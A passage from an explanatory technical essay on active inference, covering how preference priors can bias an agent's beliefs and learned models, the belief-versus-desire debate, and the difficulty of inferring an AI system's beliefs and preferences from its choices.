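Suppose a hard goal gives the target square a preference of 0.99 and each of the other eight squares 0.00125. An agent certain it will be on one particular non-target square has a risk of 6.68, while an agent with no idea where it will be has a risk of 3.75. Without shaping, a familiar route that passes through three other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 20.06 over four steps. A completely unfamiliar plan looks better because its total is only 14.98. With hard shaping, each step has its own preferred square, and the intended route matches these preferences, so its total falls to 0.04.

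Torresan and colleagues argue that soft preferences limit this error, but whether they do depends on how the designer spreads them. If the preference falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each step away from the target, the total risk is 9.26 for the familiar route and 2.47 for the unfamiliar plan, a larger gap than before.

Two other parts of the design kept the unshaped agents from failing more often. Their plan probabilities also depended on variational free energy, which made plans with vague forecasts less probable. They also chose the action with the highest total probability across all the plans that recommended it, rather than following the single most probable plan. The low risk assigned to unfamiliar plans even encouraged some exploration, since trying a plan shows the agent where it leads. Agents can make this mistake about unfamiliar plans even when their preferences and beliefs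 are in separate arrays, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that preferences corrupted the agent's perception, as a modeller might suspect.

### Learning with and without a task

Pazem and colleagues compared agents that had a task from the start with agents that wandered first. In their simplest environment, an animal had to wait one step after a light came on and then press a lever for food. They trained 100 agents with each method, and the choice of method made little difference to the final model for most agents.

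Having a task mattered more in a 3 × 3 grid where agents could detect only the strength of a food smell, which was often the same in different squares. Each group had 30 agents and trained for 40,000 episodes. The agents with a task could predict 65 steps in a row after 17,500 episodes, while the wandering agents needed 28,000.

An agent can score better on these averages by avoiding places it can't predict. Pazem and colleagues therefore tested the finished models with random actions and counted how many steps each agent predicted before its first mistake. The middle half of the wandering agents predicted 36 to 40 steps, compared with 25 to 39 for the task-trained agents. When the agents could keep several candidate belief states and discard those that the readings ruled out, every wandering agent whose model had converged reached 76 steps, while the middle half of the task-trained agents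 reached 47 to 73.

The agents with a task learned sooner, but their models ended up less reliable. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the preferences, because each group used the scaling parameter that worked best for it. The task-trained agents used −3, which favours low expected free energy, and the wandering agents used +1, which favours high expected free energy. Testing with random actions is still a good way to find gaps in any model that an agent learned while pursuing a goal.

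### Signs that preferences have contaminated learning

When an agent learns from biased beliefs, the errors become part of its model. Suppose food is near half the time and the forager, which prefers smells, uses its preferences as the prior at every step. On average, it then assigns a probability of 0.71 to food being near. If it learned its likelihood from these beliefs, starting with the correct A, its first estimate of the chance of a smell would be 0.69 instead of 0.90 near food, and 0.03 instead of 0.10 far from food.

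If the forager preferred to avoid smells, the same readings would give estimates of 0.97 and 0.31. Two agents with the same sensor and history would form different beliefs about how the sensor works because their preferences differed.

A modeller should look for the following signs in the saved beliefs and learned arrays, not just in the agent's behaviour.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
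| The agent believes it is in preferred states more often than it really is | Preferences in the prior over states | Compare average beliefs with the true frequencies in a simulation |
| The learned sensor model is wrong even where the agent has plenty of data | Learning from biased beliefs | Relearn A from the same history with a different C |
| Actions seem to succeed more often in the learned model than in the saved history | Learning from optimistic forecasts | Relearn B using beliefs inferred without preferences |
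| Predictions are good on the usual route and poor elsewhere | The goal determined which data the agent collected | Test the model with random actions, then add exploratory data |
| The agent increasingly prefers whatever it observes most often | Preferences learned from experience | Freeze the preferences and repeat the run |
| The preferences shift after each model update | Preferences computed from the model | Hold the original goal fixed and recompute the preferences with the old model |

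## Judging whether a preference prior is a belief or a desire

A programmer who can edit an agent's arrays can find out whether its preferences affect its perception, but not whether a preference distribution is a desire or a belief about what the agent will observe. Researchers who give different answers are often addressing different questions. One is whether the mathematics contains two objects or only one. Another is whether the two objects, if there are two, play different roles. A third is whether an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can tell its beliefs from its preferences, which may be impossible even if the roles differ.

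### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by what should happen when the mind and the world don't match. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) call this the direction of fit in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. A belief has a mind-to-world direction, meaning the agent should adjust it to fit the world. A desire has a world-to-mind direction, meaning the agent does well when the world comes to match it. Someone who believes there is milk at home and finds none should drop the belief, while someone who wants milk should go and buy some.

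By this test, the forager's C is a desire. After ten readings of "none" in the same spot, the forager is almost certain there is no food there, but its C still assigns probability 0.8 to a smell. Because of this mismatch, staying put scores poorly and the forager moves. D is a belief, since the forager replaces it with a posterior after the first reading.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that C works as a desire because the agent uses it as a benchmark for choosing plans and revises it, if at all, independently of its beliefs about the environment. They call such an agent Humean, after David Hume's view that belief alone never motivates action.

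Whether an array represents a belief or a desire depends on what the program does with it, not on the letter that names it. In Sajid and colleagues' experiments, D contained the state preferences. In robot controllers that predict movement towards a target, the prior that contains the goal also shapes perception.

To judge whether C is a belief or a desire, we also have to look at how the array changes. Junker and colleagues illustrate Sajid and colleagues' learning rule with an agent that visits an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent orders at random and keeps a tally. It happens to choose spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating spaghetti for the rest of its life. A person would learn from the taste, sometimes after a single bite. If C and the agent's beliefs both follow the frequency of what it observes, the agent will come to like whatever it expects,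 and the two arrays will play the same role.

But a preference can change without being a belief. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a pointing task in which the preference switches to a new target once the user has selected the old one. The switch is a change of priorities, because the old preference wasn't wrong about anything.

C passes the test easily if no rule ever updates it. In most agents C is a constant, and a thermostat's temperature setting would pass too. The result therefore shows what C does in the program, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the agent wants something as a person does.

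### Preferences as predictions

Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark reject the division between beliefs and desires. In a 2020 reply to critics, which Yon and colleagues quote, they and Sander Van de Cruys wrote that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which bring about actions. As Junker and colleagues explain his view, the agent predicts what it would observe if it had already acted, and the resulting prediction error drives the movement. The precision of the prediction determines how strongly it motivates the agent.

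This view is appealing because it would explain perception, movement and choice with one kind of state and one rule. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) develops it by giving some predictions, called "first priors", priority over others. The paper uses these to explain how predictions can motivate a person.

Junker and colleagues reply that the literature contains two theories. In one, the agent expects good outcomes, whatever the evidence, and acts to make them happen. The mountain car that Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel trained in 2009 works like this, and Clark's account fits it well. In the other, the agent compares the forecast for each plan with its preferred outcomes, as the forager does. The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes this second kind of agent in terms that belong to the first, as having an implicit prior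 belief that it will realise its preferences.

The forager does have a belief of that sort, since it assigns a probability of 0.553 to following plan a. But it computes this number from C and its forecasts, so its belief about its own behaviour presupposes a separate preference. Junker and colleagues also point out that a "belief" in Bayesian statistics is just a probability distribution, with no particular direction of fit.

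Any rewards can be turned into a probability distribution by exponentiating and normalising them. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show that a plan's expected reward then differs from its expected log preference only by a constant, so maximising one maximises the other. This change of notation doesn't turn the rewards into expectations about the future. Rosas and colleagues describe the conversion as the foundation of active inference, so C being a distribution is no evidence that it is a belief.

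### The case for keeping desires

Yon and colleagues' main objection to the single-state view is that one state can't be both a belief and a desire. A person reaching for a mug has to represent both where the hand is and where it should be. If a single prediction places the hand at the mug, the person has to give less weight to sensory evidence that the hand is somewhere else. Yet people watch their movements and correct them as they reach. *Active inference and speech motor control* also discusses this objection.

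The robot joint from earlier, at 20 degrees with a target of 60, shows the conflict. If the controller gives the goal a weight of 0.9 and the sensor 0.1, the goal is strong, but the controller's belief settles at 56 degrees, which is badly wrong. Reversing the weights brings the belief much closer to the true angle, at 24 degrees, but weakens the goal. Keeping the goal and the belief in separate arrays removes this trade-off.

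Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence. People with drug addictions can expect a substance to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. A theory with only predictions has trouble explaining how people's urges can conflict with their expectations.

Another objection is the dark room problem. If an agent only wants its predictions to come true, it could sit in a dark room, predict darkness and always be right. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the solutions proposed within predictive coding either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealised model that is literally false of real systems.

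In 2020, Klein added an argument about learning, which Junker and colleagues summarise. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" makes an agent drink. The prediction has to resist evidence, or going thirsty for a long time without drinking would weaken it. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it has to abandon the prediction at once. An agent without desires would need a belief with exceptions for every such case, while an agent with separate desires could lower the value it places on the water.

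These objections are strong against an agent whose goals are its predictions, but they don't apply to the forager. Without preferences, it would rate a plan certain to end far from food as highly as one certain to reach it. With C in the score, the plan that ends far from food has an expected free energy of 1.471, compared with 0.336 for plan a. The forager leaves its dark room because the readings there are bad, however predictable they are.

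Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that active inference has no mathematical term for desire. They trace the theory's development from predictive coding to distinguish its formulations, and conclude that the formal models contain desire-like elements. Junker and colleagues agree, but say the theory then has to give up its claim to explain the mind with predictions alone, which is a real loss for a theory of the brain but doesn't matter for engineering.

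### Desired outcomes as constraints

Kouw regards desired outcomes as requirements on the result of inference, so he thinks they belong among its constraints and not in the agent's prior knowledge. He compares his information constraint with earlier work by Thijs van de Laar and co-authors, who limited the probability that an agent would violate a specification, much like a safety requirement.

A constraint of that kind differs from a target distribution. Suppose the designer requires the forager to read "none" at most 20% of the time. Plan c, which is certain to reach food, meets the requirement at 10%, while plan a fails at 26%. Under the target distribution (0.8, 0.2), plan c overshoots and plan a scores better. Designers who think of a goal as a minimum standard usually mean the constraint.

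Kouw's own agent follows his principle only in part, because its model still contains a "goal prior" for every predicted observation. The forecasts stay accurate because they are fixed to the model, whether or not the goal is called a prior.

### Preferences as typical states

A more ambitious reason for treating preferences as beliefs is that a system's preferred states can be read as the ones it typically occupies, such as being in water for a fish. *A World unto Itself* (2019) describes organisms as models of what ought to be the case, given the kind of creature they are. *Conscious active inference I* uses the term "self-evidencing" to mean that an organism, by avoiding undesirable outcomes, gathers evidence for the model it embodies.

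The identity between preference and evidence holds under specific conditions. Suppose that, at each step, a forager near food stays near it with probability 0.9, and a forager far from food reaches it with probability 0.7. In the long run it is near food with a probability p that satisfies

p = 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p),

so p = 0.875. Its sensor then returns a smell 80% of the time. These are exactly the preferences from earlier sections, (0.875, 0.125) over states and (0.8, 0.2) over readings. If the forager's model is accurate, its long-run evidence for a smell equals its preference for one.

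The two differ before the system settles. A forager that starts with even odds of being near food has a probability of 0.5 of smelling it, then 0.74, 0.788 and 0.798 at the next three steps. In the steady state, the predicted probability of a smell averages 0.8 over all histories, but it still depends on the forager's readings. After "none", this forager believes food is near with probability 0.4375 and predicts a smell at the next step with probability 0.73.

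That belief of 0.4375 was an error when preferences replaced D, but here it is correct because the forager really is near food 87.5% of the time. Using preferences as a prior is harmless for an agent that already gets what it wants as often as it wants it, but causes errors for an agent that is still searching, which is when it most needs accurate beliefs.

Typical states are also a poor guide to preferences when conditions are bad. If food becomes scarce and the forager's chance of reaching it from far away falls from 0.7 to 0.1, its long-run probability of being near food falls to 0.5. On the steady-state reading, the forager now prefers being near food less. A defender can answer that the relevant frequencies are those of the forager's species over many lifetimes, not those of one individual in a famine. But then the preferences come from the species' history and the evidence from the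 individual's model, so there are two distributions again. The physics derivations of expected free energy, which start from a system's typical behaviour, don't remove this difference.

### What choices reveal

An outside observer may have no arrays to inspect. Economists and psychologists often infer beliefs and preferences from choices, but different pairs can produce the same choices. Rosas and colleagues give a general recipe. Take an agent that maximises expected utility, and choose a function g(u) = α + βu that is positive for every outcome, with α above zero. Multiply the probability of each outcome by g(u), renormalise, and divide each utility by g(u). If an action's expected utility was U, it is now

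U / (α + βU),

which rises whenever U does. The new agent therefore ranks all its options as the old one did. For α = 1 these are the rotations named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who studied them in the 1960s.

We can reuse the gamble from the discussion of optimistic inference, this time treating the preference weights as utilities. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, the recipe gives a second agent that is wildly optimistic.

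| | Accurate agent | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the risky action succeeds | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Utility of the goal, middling and bad results | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.90, 0.50 |
| Expected utility of the risky action | 0.188 | 0.949 |
| Expected utility of the safe action | 0.090 | 0.900 |

Both agents gamble, and they would make the same choice as each other in any other gamble over the same three results. One has an accurate forecast and cares a great deal about the goal, while the other is nearly content with the middling result but thinks it is very unlikely to lose. A programmer could tell them apart by changing the preferences and checking whether the forecast changes too, since the optimistic agent's forecast depends on its utilities.

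Probabilities and utilities can swap roles, because expected utility is a sum of their products. For the accurate agent's risky action, rescaling the utilities of 0.90 and 0.01 to sum to one gives "probabilities" of 0.989 and 0.011, and multiplying the old probabilities by 0.91 gives "utilities" of 0.182 and 0.728. The total is still 0.188. But the original probabilities depended on the action, so the new agent's utilities do too, while its beliefs about the results stay fixed whatever it does. Such an agent is implausible, but no choice it makes would rule it out.

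Giving the agent new evidence does not always help to show whether a preference prior is a belief or a desire. Suppose food is on the left or the right, and two foragers differ in both D and C.

| | Forager 1 | Forager 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D: food on the left, on the right | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| C: food found on the left, found on the right, nothing found | 1, 1, 0 | 1.6, 0.4, 0 |
| Expected value of going left, going right | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
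| Belief in "left" after a scent trail points right | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Expected value of going left, going right after the trail | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.16, 0.36 |

One forager thinks food is usually on the left, while the other has no opinion about where food is but likes the food on the left better. Both go left without the trail and right after seeing it. The trail is correct nine times out of ten, and after seeing it, both foragers value left and right in a ratio of 4 to 9.

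An observer who knows more about how the foragers decide can tell them apart. If they choose by softmax, forager 1 goes right after the trail with probability 0.595 and forager 2 with probability 0.550. Expected free energy also includes information gain, which depends on beliefs and not on preferences. The information gain from checking the trail is 0.248 for forager 1 and 0.368 for forager 2. Given a choice between checking the trail and staying put, with no food either way, they would check it 56% and 59% of the time, respectively. But if forager 1 weighted information about 1.5 times as heavily, it would check as often as forager 2. The observer therefore has to know the decision rule, including its weights, to infer the beliefs from the choices.

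Active inference researchers often appeal to the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. The theorem shows that, under fairly mild conditions and for a given loss function, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior belief or for a limit of such priors. These researchers conclude that, with the right priors, they can describe sensible behaviour as Bayesian.

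The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, but not that it is unique. For example, if food is worth the same on both sides, the rule "go where the trail points" is optimal for any prior probability of "left" between 0.1 and 0.9. If food on the left is worth four times as much, the range is about 0.03 to 0.69. An observer who sees a forager follow the trail can therefore rule out some combinations of belief and preference, but many remain. The theorem also doesn't show that the forager stores any of these priors.

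### Preferences over one's own beliefs

The direction-of-fit test assumes that desires concern the world. People also care about what they believe, such as that they are competent or that their side is right. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, extend C to cover the agent's own beliefs. Their agent chooses the belief Q(s) that maximises

U[Q,o] − λ KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)],

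where U is the utility of holding that belief after observation o, and λ is the cost of changing one's mind. They divide U into an affective part, for how pleasant the belief is, and an accuracy part with weight α. If the affective part is constant and α and λ are both 1, the agent minimises ordinary variational free energy.

If the pleasantness of a belief is the average of a value v(s) over states, the best belief is

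Q(s) ∝ P(s) P(o|s)^(α/λ) exp(v(s)/λ).

Suppose two foragers start with even odds that food is near or far, and both get a sensor reading of "none". One gets a value of 1 from believing that food is near, and the other gets the same value from believing that it is far. With α = λ = 1, the first assigns a probability of 0.23 to food being near and the second assigns 0.04, while the correct probability is 0.10. They have the same sensors and evidence, but they disagree because they prefer different conclusions.

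When λ rises to 10, the foragers' beliefs become 0.47 and 0.42. They are now closer to each other, but only because neither has moved far from the prior, and both are much further from the truth. Hyland and Albarracin find the same pattern in their simulations of polarisation. As λ or α increases, the two agents' beliefs converge, though not necessarily on the Bayesian answer. In another simulation, an agent chooses between evidence for and against its favoured belief. When the favourable evidence requires a larger change of mind, the agent chooses it at low λ but chooses the unfavourable evidence at high λ. The simulations qualitatively reproduce familiar human biases, but Hyland and Albarracin have not yet fitted the model to human data.

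The mathematics here has two objects, but the preferences still enter perception, this time by design. The agent can satisfy a preference about its beliefs without changing anything in the world. The value v(s) also multiplies the prior, as a biased state prior does. From a single update, an observer couldn't tell the first forager from an unbiased one that started with a prior of 0.73 for nearby food.

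### Reading beliefs and desires off an AI system

In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, propose using active inference to describe artificial agents. They borrow the method from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain it. In a model of an AI system, the posteriors would represent the system's beliefs and the prior preferences its desires, whether or not the system itself runs on active inference.

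Their example is a small T-maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, where the agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. They measure the agent's empowerment, or control over its next observation, and label each level as a degree of agency. At the start, empowerment is 1 bit (intermediate agency), because going left and going right have the same predicted results and only visiting the cue differs. Inside an arm, which the agent can't leave, it is 0 bits (low agency). After the cue, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits (high agency), because all three actions have different results. They suggest that regulators use physical constraints for agents with no agency, and norms or changes to preferences for agents with a lot of it.

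All three levels come from one agent with one set of preferences, at different points in the same maze. The measure also ignores C, since it counts what the agent could do, not what it would choose. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand, so the example calculates a measure of control from known arrays, but the proposal requires inferring a system's unknown beliefs and preferences from its behaviour.

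That step rests on strong assumptions. Wilson and colleagues draw the analogy with psychiatry on the condition that active inference captures the basic structure of agency. They also assume the decision rule is always rational, so any odd behaviour must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a bad model. A system whose only fault is bad planning would then appear to have strange desires.

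Even if both assumptions hold, it is hard to tell the accurate gambler from the optimistic one by their choices. To stop an AI system from gambling, a developer would have to change its preferences if it resembled the accurate gambler, or correct its forecast if it resembled the optimistic one. To find out which it resembled, the developer would need to inspect the forecast or already know the exact rule by which the system turns forecasts and preferences into actions.
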